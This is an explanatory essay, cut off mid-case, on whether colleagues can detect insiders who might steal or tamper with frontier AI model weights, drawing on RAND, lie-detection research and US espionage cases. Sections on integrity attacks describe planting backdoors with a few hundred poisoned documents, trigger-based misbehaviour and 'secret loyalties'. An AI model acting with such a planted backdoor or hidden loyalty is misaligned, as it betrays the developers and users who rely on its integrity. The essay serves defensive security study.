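# Can colleagues detect untrustworthy insiders with access to frontier AI model weights?

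## Insiders at AI labs and what it means to detect one

An insider is someone who harms an organisation using access it granted them. Spies inside intelligence agencies are the best-known examples, but the term also covers bank clerks who sell customer records and technicians who wreck their employer's machinery. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, centres its definition on betrayal, in which someone is trusted with things the organisation values and exploits that trust in ways that could do damage.

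At companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), the most worrying kind of access lets a person copy a finished model or tamper with one during training. Perhaps a few hundred people at a leading company have such access. Their colleagues, meaning coworkers of similar rank, see them every day and might notice if one of them turned against the company. How likely they are to notice depends partly on what the insider wants.

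### Copying weights and tampering with training

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well on an enormous body of data. The weights are the product of everything the company spent on data, research and computing. The research institute RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that spending. According to RAND, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

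Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A company can close a customer's account or switch off its own servers, but it can't disable a copy on someone else's machines. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that the thief can then train away the model's safety measures. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. The same problems arise when a developer publishes weights on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of release as international and irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. An insider may also have access to a stronger model than any on sale. Delaney and colleagues note that companies use their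 best models internally for weeks or months before release, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters.

Tampering requires training access, which is the ability to change the data, code or settings used to train a model. The harm then comes from a model that the company itself uses and sells. In information security terms, copying breaches confidentiality and tampering breaches integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A sabotaged model might be less intelligent or waste computing power, and they expect ordinary performance tests to reveal that fairly easily.

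Subversion covers a wider range. The crudest form is a political slant, which standard evaluations tend to pick up. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. For example, it might write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues one party's interests across many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne considered backdoors feasible when they wrote, and thought that models might become capable of secret loyalties in the near future.

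Tampering with a small amount of training data can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to do this, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Outsiders can also plant backdoors by seeding public web pages or code that a company later collects as training data, but they have to get past the company's data filters. In a hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne sketch, foreign operatives first steal engineers' credentials to learn how those filters work. An insider on the right team would already know this.

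Catching an insider who has already sent the weights abroad may lead to a conviction, but the copy stays abroad. Late discovery of tampering is more useful, because the company can withdraw the model and retrain it if it can work out what the insider changed, which may be difficult. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage can compound, because today's models help produce the data and tests for their successors. Colleagues would also be looking for different signs. A thief has to move a file that may be terabytes in size, whereas a saboteur may make one small edit that looks like ordinary work.

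### How people become insiders

A colleague who notices a change in somebody needs a "before" to compare with the "after". Some insiders provide one and some do not.

RAND describes how capable states plant insiders by training people before they apply for a job and helping them become strong candidates. Many employers select on similar criteria, so an agent trained for one company will often suit another. Coworkers see a planted insider playing a part from the start, and a competent one would behave steadily for several years, so colleagues may have no change to notice. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders became active only after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This is good news for detection by colleagues, but the comparison leaves out plants nobody has found.

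An employee whom an outside party recruits later does have a "before", though the "after" can look much the same. People tend to imagine recruitment as a spy making an illicit offer that a loyal employee would refuse and report. RAND stresses that the recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's own beliefs, or pass off a bribe as a fee for trying out a demo product. A person who thinks the favour is harmless has little guilt to hide. (Somebody whom the recruiter has fooled completely is hardly an insider in the ordinary sense, and Martin and Mercer accordingly treat intent as a matter of degree.)

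Coercion probably changes people more. Employees or their relatives can be threatened with violence, prosecution or financial ruin. Some blackmailers create their own leverage by asking an employee for one trivial thing, such as a copied file, and then threatening to expose it. Colleagues may well notice the strain, but it would look similar to the strain of a coworker going through a divorce.

Aggrieved employees often show the clearest change, because their colleagues see events such as a missed promotion or a feud with a manager. The difficulty is that grievances are common and untrustworthy insiders are presumably rare.

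If an engineer comes to believe, while on the job, that the company is building something dangerous, colleagues can compare the engineer's behavior with how it was before. They can't make that comparison for someone who took the job because of that belief. RAND mentions employees who want their company to be more transparent, or AI progress to be slower, as people whose beliefs a recruiter could exploit. Many loyal staff hold the same opinions, so the opinions alone are very weak evidence that someone is untrustworthy.

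These routes overlap. A foreign intelligence service may look for an employee with a grievance, encourage it, and then use threats once the employee has done something illegal. Martin and Mercer therefore rate insiders on separate scales, including timing and the degree of outside direction. They judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, could do the most harm.

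### RAND's security levels and the public record

Whether a company has prepared for any of these people depends on which attackers it set out to stop. RAND defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Where insiders come in |
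|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Not covered |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Expressly left out |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Covered for the first time, including disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber units | State operations can use placed, bribed or coerced staff |
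| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | As at SL4, with far greater resources behind the insider |

A company at SL2 can have decent defences against hackers but hardly any against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 should protect it against an angry employee acting alone. Defending against an employee directed by a major intelligence service is harder and falls under SL4 or SL5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach for everyone. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

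No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported no known cases as of December 2025, and nothing made public by early December 2026 appears to change that. In September 2026, American AI companies complained to the authorities about distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs and requires no access to that model's weights (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The alleged bugging of a conference room at OpenAI involved a recording device (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*), and OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights, according to TechSpot (October 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested...*). RAND does count at least one irreversible leak of a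 leading model, and arguably two, citing a model from Meta and one from Mistral. Both companies had already shared those models with outsiders.

This record is not very reassuring. In a July 2026 report on containment failures at AI labs, the broadcaster KQED noted that no law in force requires developers to disclose such failures to the public in the way that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A developer could just as easily stay silent about stolen weights. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company whose weights were copied might not know it either. Bengio and colleagues found that public commitments also vary, with some developers undertaking to secure their weights against insiders and others making no public security commitments at all.

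### Four steps, multiplied

Colleagues can stop an insider only if four things happen in order. First, the insider has to show behaviour of concern, meaning conduct that a security office would want to know about, such as unexplained copying, sudden wealth or threats. Second, a colleague has to notice it and not mistake it for ordinary behaviour, such as an engineer working late. Third, the colleague has to report it to somebody with the power to act. Fourth, the organisation has to investigate, reach the right conclusion and cut off access in time.

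The share of insiders who get caught this way is the product of four rates:

P(caught) = P(shows) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(acted on correctly, if reported)

Each rate applies only to the cases left after the previous step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 insiders show some warning sign. Colleagues notice 60% of those, which leaves 48. They report a quarter of what they notice, which leaves 12, and the organisation handles half of those reports correctly, so it catches 6 of the 100 insiders. If colleagues noticed every insider who showed a sign and nothing else changed, the total would rise only to 10. Doubling the reporting rate instead would raise it to 12.

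Real figures for the four rates are harder to combine than invented ones because they tend to come from different groups of people, and because a flagrant insider is more likely than a careful one to pass every step towards detection. Many of the figures also come from insiders who were caught, which makes detection by colleagues look more effective than it is. Having more colleagues helps because only one of them has to speak up, but they see much the same things, and each may assume that someone else has already reported the problem. Multiplying the rates also leaves out other routes to detection, such as computer logs, which may expose someone no coworker suspected.

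The 6 in 100 is a hit rate, the share of real insiders that a method flags. Any method also has a false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people that it flags. The two rates describe different groups, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a security office that flagged everyone would have a hit rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate would also be 100%. To work out how many of the flagged people are real insiders, we need both rates and the base rate, which is the share of people with access who are insiders. Bayes' rule combines the three, but nobody knows the base rate for AI labs.

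### Catching insiders and vouching for people

The claim that colleagues sometimes catch insiders needs very different evidence from the claim that being well known to colleagues shows that someone is trustworthy, though the two sound similar. A few cases in which a coworker raised the alarm are enough to establish the first claim, and it would remain true even if coworkers missed nineteen insiders out of twenty.

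The second claim concerns what we can infer when nobody has raised an alarm. We can learn something from that only if insiders usually arouse suspicion in their colleagues. In the invented example, colleagues noticed something about 48 of the 100 insiders. The coworkers of the other 52 would have vouched for them in good faith, just as the coworkers of nearly every innocent employee would. A good reputation is weak evidence of innocence, because a larger share of innocent people have one. It is also nearly a requirement for the job, since organisations seldom give sensitive access to people they distrust.

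Settling the second claim would require knowing how often untrustworthy insiders seem ordinary to people who know them well, and how often innocent people do. Stories of alert coworkers can't establish either rate, no matter how many are collected.

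## How well people judge the honesty of someone they know

Judging a coworker can involve at least three different skills: spotting a lie as it is told, rating someone's character, and predicting that a particular person will commit a rare betrayal. AI companies need staff who can predict betrayal, but psychologists have mostly measured the other two skills.

### Spotting a lie

The usual figure for people's accuracy at telling lies from truths is 54%, where guessing would give 50%. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) arrived at it by pooling 206 published and unpublished reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 40 people watched 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute each and decided which of them were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies. Judges tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47%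 of the lies. They mistook the other 39% of the truths for lies.

Hardly any group of judges did much better. The best group averaged 73% accuracy and the worst 31%, and half of the groups fell between 50% and 58%. Bond and DePaulo attribute much of this to a stereotype. People expect liars to look anxious and ashamed, but most liars easily excuse their own lies and feel little anxiety or shame.

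Unlike these judges, colleagues know the speaker and haven't been told to expect lies. The second difference may matter more, and it is central to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains that people believe others until something triggers suspicion, and that before then it doesn't even occur to them to doubt. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction or information from a third party. Without a trigger, people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time approaches zero, according to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a 2021 commentary on the theory.

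If that is right, the laboratory figures overstate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of ordinary coworkers. This is easy to believe of the false-alarm rate, since a team whose members disbelieved 39% of one another's honest statements could hardly function. Levine considers the default of believing others sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it. In a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, people who lack specific evidence make an informed guess from what they know about people in general. But Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behavior. Both predict that coworkers will normally trust one another.

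Outside the laboratory, people seem to catch lies mainly through facts. For *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021), 25 students logged every lie they detected over ten weeks. They logged 67 lies and had no prior suspicion of 61% of them. In those cases, 83% of the clues were things like physical evidence, prior knowledge or a third person's remark, and only 17% concerned the liar's behaviour. Fewer than half of the 67 lies came out within ten minutes. The sample was small, and the students could only log lies they had caught or thought they had caught.

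Controlled experiments support the same conclusion. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), which Sánchez and colleagues review, judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who also had relevant background facts.

All of this assumes that the insider lies. An engineer who copies a file at night may never have to lie about it to colleagues, because they have no reason to ask.

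### Friends, partners and strangers

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker, so the 54% figure applies only to judges who didn't know the speaker. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) tested whether friends do better, using 45 pairs of students who had known each other for about a month. One friend watched film clips, some funny and some distressing, and either reacted naturally or faked the opposite reaction. The other friend then watched recordings of that person's face and a stranger's, and guessed which reactions were fake. Judges were right 61% of the time about friends and 48% about strangers.

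Friends had a real advantage, but it shrank where it would matter most for catching an insider. Judges also had to guess whether the clip had been pleasant or unpleasant. They read their friends better than strangers when the reactions were sincere, but no better when they were faked. The advantage dropped most sharply when a friend was hiding an unpleasant emotion. Morris and colleagues suggest that friends may avoid seeing what the other person wants to keep private, perhaps unknowingly.

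Morris and colleagues brought the pairs back five months later and had the judges rate both new recordings and the old ones. Close friends scored 66% on new recordings of their friend, up from 56% at the start, though the rise was not statistically significant. They still scored 56% on the old recordings, so it was apparently the friends who had become easier to read, rather than the judges who had become better at reading them. Less close friends, who are probably a better model for most coworkers, did not improve at all.

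People who like each other may gradually let more show, but this change in the person being judged is unlikely to help colleagues detect untrustworthy insiders, who have every reason to stay guarded.

In an experiment by Anderson (1999), which Morris and colleagues describe, people said truthfully or falsely whether they found somebody else attractive. Their romantic partners judged their honesty less accurately than strangers did and were more inclined to believe them, particularly when the truth would have threatened the relationship. Coworkers have less at stake than romantic partners, but a team suffers if an engineer it depends on turns out to be a thief, and that gives its members some reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

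### Why familiarity makes people sure

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers before the semester. At the start of the semester and again six weeks later, each roommate predicted how the other would fill in questionnaires about personality, self-esteem and favourite activities. Their average confidence rose from 63% to about 70%, but their accuracy at predicting the pattern of the other person's answers did not rise significantly. On a list of ten traits, they thought they had matched about 5.6 of the answers exactly but had matched only 2.3, which was still better than chance.

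Swann and Gill explain this by the richness of an impression. As people spend time together, they collect details and fit them into a coherent picture, and a detailed, coherent picture feels true. But irrelevant details enrich an impression as much as relevant ones. In one of Swann and Gill's examples, someone who knows that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that the partner has had few lovers. Similarly, a coworker may know an engineer's children, lunch order and taste in programming languages, and feel that this knowledge supports a view about the engineer's loyalty, even though hardly any of it does.

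*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples from lie detection research and found a correlation of only .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Judges who had a closer relationship with the speaker felt more confident. More confident judges were also more likely to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true.

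A later paper, *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, objects that such correlations compare people rather than decisions. Confident people may be no more accurate than hesitant ones, yet each person may be right more often when they feel sure. The paper reports that high-confidence decisions about whether someone is lying are more accurate than low-confidence ones. This gives a security office a reason to ask how sure a worried colleague is, but it does not show that knowing someone for a long time makes the colleague's certainty more reliable.

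### Rating character

Most of what colleagues believe about each other concerns general character rather than particular statements. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples in which friends, relatives, coworkers and strangers had rated a total of 44,178 people on the five broad traits that personality psychologists commonly use. One test of accuracy is whether two people who rate the same person agree. A correlation measures this agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

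| Trait | Two friends | Two work colleagues | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .38 | .28 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .46 | .37 | .40 |
| Openness | .43 | .29 | .30 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .29 | .27 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .32 | .28 |

Colleagues agree with each other in their judgments of a person about as much as strangers do. This is partly because the strangers in these studies often watched the same stretch of behaviour, which made agreement easier. Even so, years of working together seem to increase agreement surprisingly little.

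A correlation of .30 is useful for research on large groups but weak for picking out individuals. Suppose two colleagues rate everyone in a department for dependability, and their ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at .30. If the first colleague puts someone in the bottom tenth, the second will do the same about 22% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The two colleagues are picking up something real, but if a company acted on one colleague's list, most of the people on it would not be on the other's.

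Asking more people helps. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .30 and ten raters, this comes to 3 / 3.7, or about .81. Connelly and Ones therefore recommend about ten raters in such cases. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from one rater to the next. If somebody misleads all ten colleagues in the same way, their ratings will agree closely and all be wrong.

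Agreement is also a poor test for the traits that matter here. Honesty is not one of the five traits. The nearest are probably agreeableness and conscientiousness, but many people who are pleasant and punctual still steal. Connelly and Ones found that knowing someone intimately made judgments much more accurate for inner traits such as emotional stability, but only slightly more accurate for traits that carry strong social approval or disapproval, such as agreeableness. People hide behaviour that would count against them, so observers see less of it. Honesty carries more approval than almost any other trait. Bond and DePaulo cite a survey in which students rated 555 words for personality traits and ranked being a liar lowest.

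The same problem affects coworkers' reports of misconduct. Employees who pad their expenses know about every false claim they have made, including those their coworkers never hear about. Coworkers should therefore be decent witnesses to shouting, lateness and drinking at lunch, but poor witnesses to anything people do alone at a keyboard, such as copying model weights.

Colleagues' impressions have practical value. According to Connelly and Ones, personality ratings by other people predict job performance substantially better than self-ratings do. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality*, a study in which 291 people rated 97 acquaintances, found this advantage even among raters who knew the person only outside work. But people want others to see their good performance and show it every week, so these findings may not extend to dishonesty, which people try to hide.

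### From character to betrayal

Judging whether someone will betray an employer is harder than rating their character or spotting a lie, and the psychologist David Funder's model of accurate judgement helps to explain why. As Connelly and Ones summarise it, the person has to do something relevant to the trait, and the observer has to be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. An employee who will turn against the company in two years may have done nothing relevant yet, so even a perfect observer would have nothing to see. An impression that was accurate when formed can also become wrong later.

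Once insiders begin a betrayal, they take care to hide it especially from colleagues, who are the most likely to understand what an odd command or an unnecessary copy means. Spies have kept the trust of close colleagues while spying.

Insider betrayal is so rare that colleagues' ability to predict it is almost impossible to measure directly. Laboratory researchers can arrange for half of all statements to be lies, but a study of real betrayal would have to collect colleagues' ratings of a large workforce and wait to see who betrayed the company. If one employee in a thousand eventually did, a study of 10,000 people would contain ten cases, and it would miss any that the company never discovered. The best available evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on judging lies and character. These give some reason to expect that colleagues would be worse at predicting betrayal than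 at the laboratory tasks, because in those tasks the judge at least sees the relevant behaviour.

### What a baseline is worth

The best argument that familiarity helps people judge honesty is that longtime coworkers know how an engineer used to behave, so they may notice a change that an outside investigator would miss.

Experiments give this argument modest support. Bond and DePaulo found 21 comparisons between judges who had seen a speaker beforehand and judges who had not. Average accuracy was 55.9% for judges who had seen the speaker and 52.3% for those who had not. Judges also believed familiar speakers more often. These judges had seen the speaker only briefly, whereas colleagues may have shared an office for three years. The 13-point advantage for friends in the film-clip experiment suggests that longer acquaintance may improve accuracy more.

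Knowing how someone normally behaves may do more to protect innocent people than to expose guilty ones. Levine (2022) points out in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that some honest people come across as dishonest. He gives himself as an example. He is dyslexic and sometimes transposes things, which a stranger might take for deceit but a friend would recognise as dyslexia. A coworker who knows that an engineer always avoids eye contact won't report it as suspicious. This lowers the false-alarm rate, which is valuable when nearly everyone is innocent.

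Levine advises interviewers to ignore manner altogether and check what a person says against what they know of the context. Colleagues are well placed to do this. If an engineer says they copied a model to run an evaluation, a security officer has little way of judging the story, but a teammate may know that the evaluation finished last month. Knowledge of the work is therefore a colleague's most useful asset, and a teammate who barely knows the engineer personally may have as much of it as a close friend.

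Colleagues who know how a person normally behaves may still miss a gradual change. They also know what is going on in the person's life, such as a new baby, a bad back or an argument with a landlord, so they have an innocent explanation for most changes they do notice.

### Three hypothetical colleagues

The first case is an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service trained before she applied for the job. Her colleagues have a baseline for her behavior, but it comes from watching her maintain her cover. Ten of them might agree in rating her highly because they have all seen the same act. She has also had years to prepare her lies, and Bond and DePaulo found that judges had slightly more trouble detecting prepared lies than spontaneous ones. The company can learn almost nothing about her honesty from how much her friends like her. She is most likely to be caught out on a fact. For example,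 a coworker who attended the university on her CV may notice that she has never heard of a professor everybody there knew.

The second colleague joined honestly, fell into debt four years later and then accepted money from a recruiter. Familiarity ought to help most in this case, because a friend at the next desk knew him before any of this happened. The friend may well notice strain and may even hear about the debt. But he will then attribute everything else he sees, including the private phone calls and the late nights, to the debt. When the recruiter's money arrives, the strain may ease, and the friend will be glad that things seem to be improving.

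Knowing about the debt is still useful to him. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues (2013) in which judges who knew only the speakers' incentives to lie or tell the truth were right 97% of the time. The incentives in that experiment must have predicted lying almost perfectly. Debt predicts betrayal far less well, since most people who owe money never sell anything they shouldn't. Debt is a reason to offer help and perhaps to check the access logs, but it is not nearly enough to justify an accusation.

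The third is a researcher who comes to believe that the company is about to do something catastrophic and decides to leak the weights or sabotage a training run. His colleagues rate him as careful, principled and truthful, and they are right. Their rating doesn't predict his decision because it doesn't cover how he would act if his principles conflicted with his employer's interests. A conscientious person may be more likely than a lazy one to act on such a belief. He may also feel little guilt, so he is unlikely to show the anxiety that people expect of a liar.

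A change in what an employee thinks he is entitled to do about his opinions would be better evidence of untrustworthiness than the opinions themselves, which many loyal employees share. A close colleague is better placed than a background investigator to see this change. Someone who has argued with him about AI risk over lunch for two years could notice when he starts talking about stopping the company instead of persuading it.

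## What colleagues noticed in espionage cases

Spies have worked for years with colleagues who liked them, and after an arrest investigators usually ask those colleagues what they noticed. The most complete public records are about Americans who spied against their own government. These records omit spies who haven't been caught, but they include real cases resembling the debtor who takes a recruiter's money and the researcher who acts on principle.

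### What showed, and for how long

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used press reports, court papers and other open sources to study 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Investigators intercepted 54 of them before they could pass anything on. Fifty-six of the other 155 continued for at least five years, so their coworkers had plenty of time to notice something.

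Long spying careers have become rarer. Among people who began spying before 1980, 37% lasted five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig calls this heartening, but part of the drop may be an artefact of the data, which could not include someone who started in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015. These durations are also a poor guide to how long colleagues at an AI company would have to notice a spy. A government spy usually keeps stealing because secrets become outdated and the buyer wants more, whereas someone who copies a model's weights may need to succeed only once.

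Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 (49%). Another 52 (25%) put a different country or cause ahead of the United States, 27 (13%) were disgruntled, and 19 (9%) wanted to please a friend, lover or relative. Only five acted mainly under coercion, and all five began spying before 1980. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) studied 139 Americans charged with spying and also put money first, at 55%, followed by ideology at 24%, but put disgruntlement at only 3%. The two studies cover different people, and motives are hard to code. For example, a clerk who resents his pay and sells a document could be counted under money or disgruntlement.

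What colleagues can see depends partly on the insider's motive, since someone who sells secrets may spend the money in ways they notice. Herbig recorded the following signs, most of which are known only because someone noticed and mentioned them.

| Sign | Spies (of 209) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt before spying | 68 | 33% |
| Unexplained affluence while spying | 44 | 21% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money before spying | 36 | 17% |
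| Radically different behaviour before or during spying | 29 | 14% |
| Marital problems before spying | 20 | 10% |
| A new extramarital affair before spying | 20 | 10% |

These are minimum figures, because a debt or a divorce may never have reached the newspapers. The row on changed behaviour is most relevant to the idea that longtime coworkers will notice when someone stops acting normally. Sixteen people changed radically before they began to spy, and another 13 changed only afterwards. Even if the true total were twice as high, most of these spies would have shown no dramatic change for an attentive friend to notice.

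A looser definition of a warning sign produces a much higher figure. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) found that 80% of 150 spies had shown at least one behaviour or condition that American security rules treat as a concern. Herbig and Wiskoff could not say how common the same things were among people with secret access who never spied, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The most frequent item, at 44%, was having foreign attachments, such as relatives abroad. An AI company that treated such attachments as suspicious would have to suspect a large part of its research staff.

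### How investigators found them

No public count shows how many of these spies a coworker exposed. Herbig's count comes closest. Of its 258 mentions of a detection method, some of which come from the same case, 32% are of surveillance and 28% are of tips. But Herbig doesn't separate coworkers' tips from those of other people, such as wives or defectors. She also warns that officials often withhold or doctor such details to protect their sources. The surveillance figure is hard to interpret too. The FBI watches some embassies all the time, but otherwise it usually needs a reason to start following someone, and her count doesn't include that reason.

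*Be Aware*, an undated article on a website for military personnel, lists four main ways in which spies are discovered: American sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, a tip from a friend or spouse, and the spy's own mistakes. It has no separate category for coworkers. The article attributes about half of the arrests of Americans who held security clearances to sources inside foreign services. It gives no source for this figure, so the figure deserves limited weight. If it is roughly right, coworkers' reports account for only part of the other half, which also includes cases discovered through spouses, monitoring and the spies' own mistakes.

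Taylor and Snow found that 23% of the spies detected from 1945 to 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% from 1978 onwards. They give much of the credit for the increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to authorise electronic surveillance of foreign agents and made it easier to use the results at trial. The court approved an average of 530 surveillances a year between 1980 and 1994, whereas attorneys general had approved about 177 a year without warrants between 1965 and 1974. Taylor and Snow concede that they cannot document the law's precise contribution while so much about the cases remains secret.

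They were also amazed by how incompetent many of the spies were. Since 1976, at least 16 had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and each time the FBI found out and sent its own people to buy the secrets. Another would-be spy threw a package of classified papers over the embassy wall, and the Soviets took it for a bomb and called the fire department. One man explained his plans to a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman.

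Most of these people were caught when they tried to sell secrets, and their coworkers had little to do with it. An AI company can't rely on catching people this way, because an engineer who posts weights on the internet has no buyer for the FBI to watch, and one who sells them to a private firm may never contact an embassy.

### Colleagues who saw the documents move

In the cases where coworkers did help expose a spy, they had usually seen documents being mishandled. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian intelligence analyst for the US Navy, began passing secrets to Israel in 1984. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) describes how his supervisor came to distrust him. Pollard had lied about his dealings with another agency, he finished his work late, and he requested so many Top Secret documents that the clerk who logged them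 in could hardly keep up. The supervisor decided to get rid of him as a bad employee but did not suspect spying. At the end of a working week, a coworker saw Pollard leave with a parcel of Top Secret papers and join his wife in a car. The coworker reported this, and investigators confirmed that Pollard was regularly removing large quantities of classified papers.

Herbig and Wiskoff report that coworkers of Michael Allen, a clerk at an American naval air station in the Philippines, noticed his heavy photocopying, free spending, boasts about foreign agents, and false Philippine police credentials. The coworkers connected these signs and went to naval investigators, who filmed Allen stuffing copies of classified documents into his clothes.

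Jerry Whitworth's colleagues saw at least as much as Pollard's did. Whitworth was a Navy communications specialist who passed secrets to a spy ring run by his friend John Walker. According to Wood and Marshall-Mies, coworkers watched him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without authorisation. They saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew that he took classified material home. They assumed that he was trying to keep his work current, and none of them reported him before his arrest. Colleagues at an AI company might similarly assume that a researcher who copies a model to an unapproved machine over a weekend is just keen.

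Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant who spied for East Germany, later said from prison that two people had walked in on him while he was photographing documents, and that both had apologised and left. He also said that he had told his supervisors he no longer wanted access to secrets. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the supervisors recommended counselling but did not remove his access, because he would have been hard to replace. The details may be unreliable, since a convicted spy has reasons to blame others as well, but the reactions he describes are believable.

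Coworkers may be better at identifying an insider once they know that something has leaked. In 1984 the naval analyst Samuel Morison sent secret satellite photographs to a British defence magazine. His colleagues had already noticed his curiosity about matters outside his work, and when the pictures appeared they knew whom to name. Picking the most likely person from a small office after a leak is much easier than suspecting someone before anything has gone missing. At an AI company, identifying the insider afterwards would help more with tampering than with theft, because the company cannot get stolen weights back.

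Walker himself had been selling the Navy's cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years when his former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984. She had known for years and had gone with him to dead drops, the hiding places where a spy leaves documents and collects money. The agent who interviewed her doubted her story, partly because she had been drinking, and the FBI took several months to follow it up.

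The Walker ring also included John's brother and son. Herbig and Wiskoff found that spies in groups of three or more tended to last longer than those who worked alone or in pairs. Of the group spies, 45% lasted over five years, compared with 22% of those in pairs. Only 5% were caught within a year, compared with 39% of those who worked alone. Part of the difference is due to the many lone amateurs who failed at their first attempt. But the people who knew most about a spy were often relatives or accomplices, who had the most to lose by talking.

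### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources to the KGB from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994, apparently for about $2.5 million. Many of the apparent warning signs in his career predate the crime. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how CIA security staff had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973. In 1976 he left a briefcase of secret papers on a New York subway train. While serving in Mexico City in the early 1980s, he had a drunken shouting match with a Cuban official at an embassy reception. Some colleagues there also knew of his relationship with a Colombian diplomat, Rosario Casas Dupuy, which he should have reported but didn't.

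Ames had not yet become a spy at the time of these incidents, so a coworker who called him one because of them would have been wrong. His drinking may not have been unusual either. After his arrest, he said that other people in his part of the CIA had much more serious alcohol problems. The CIA could still have treated the incidents as reasons to keep him away from its most sensitive work. Instead, a former colleague from New York, who had become a supervisor, asked for him in 1983. The former colleague had seen Ames during the best years of his career and presumably made the request in good faith. Ames got a post that gave him access to the CIA's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. The people he would be working for there did not know about his drinking.

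Ames kept drinking after he began to spy. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994) described him as frequently drunk on the job. He also began spending heavily, buying a Jaguar and paying cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000.

In November 1989 a CIA colleague of Ames told the team looking for a mole that Ames and his wife, Rosario, were living far beyond their means. Ames had been telling people that his wife's family was rich, but the colleague had known them both in Mexico City, before the money appeared, and did not believe it. An investigator found that the couple's house had no mortgage, but he then had to turn to other duties, and an inquiry in Colombia seemed to support the story about rich in-laws. Ames kept his access to secrets for years afterwards.

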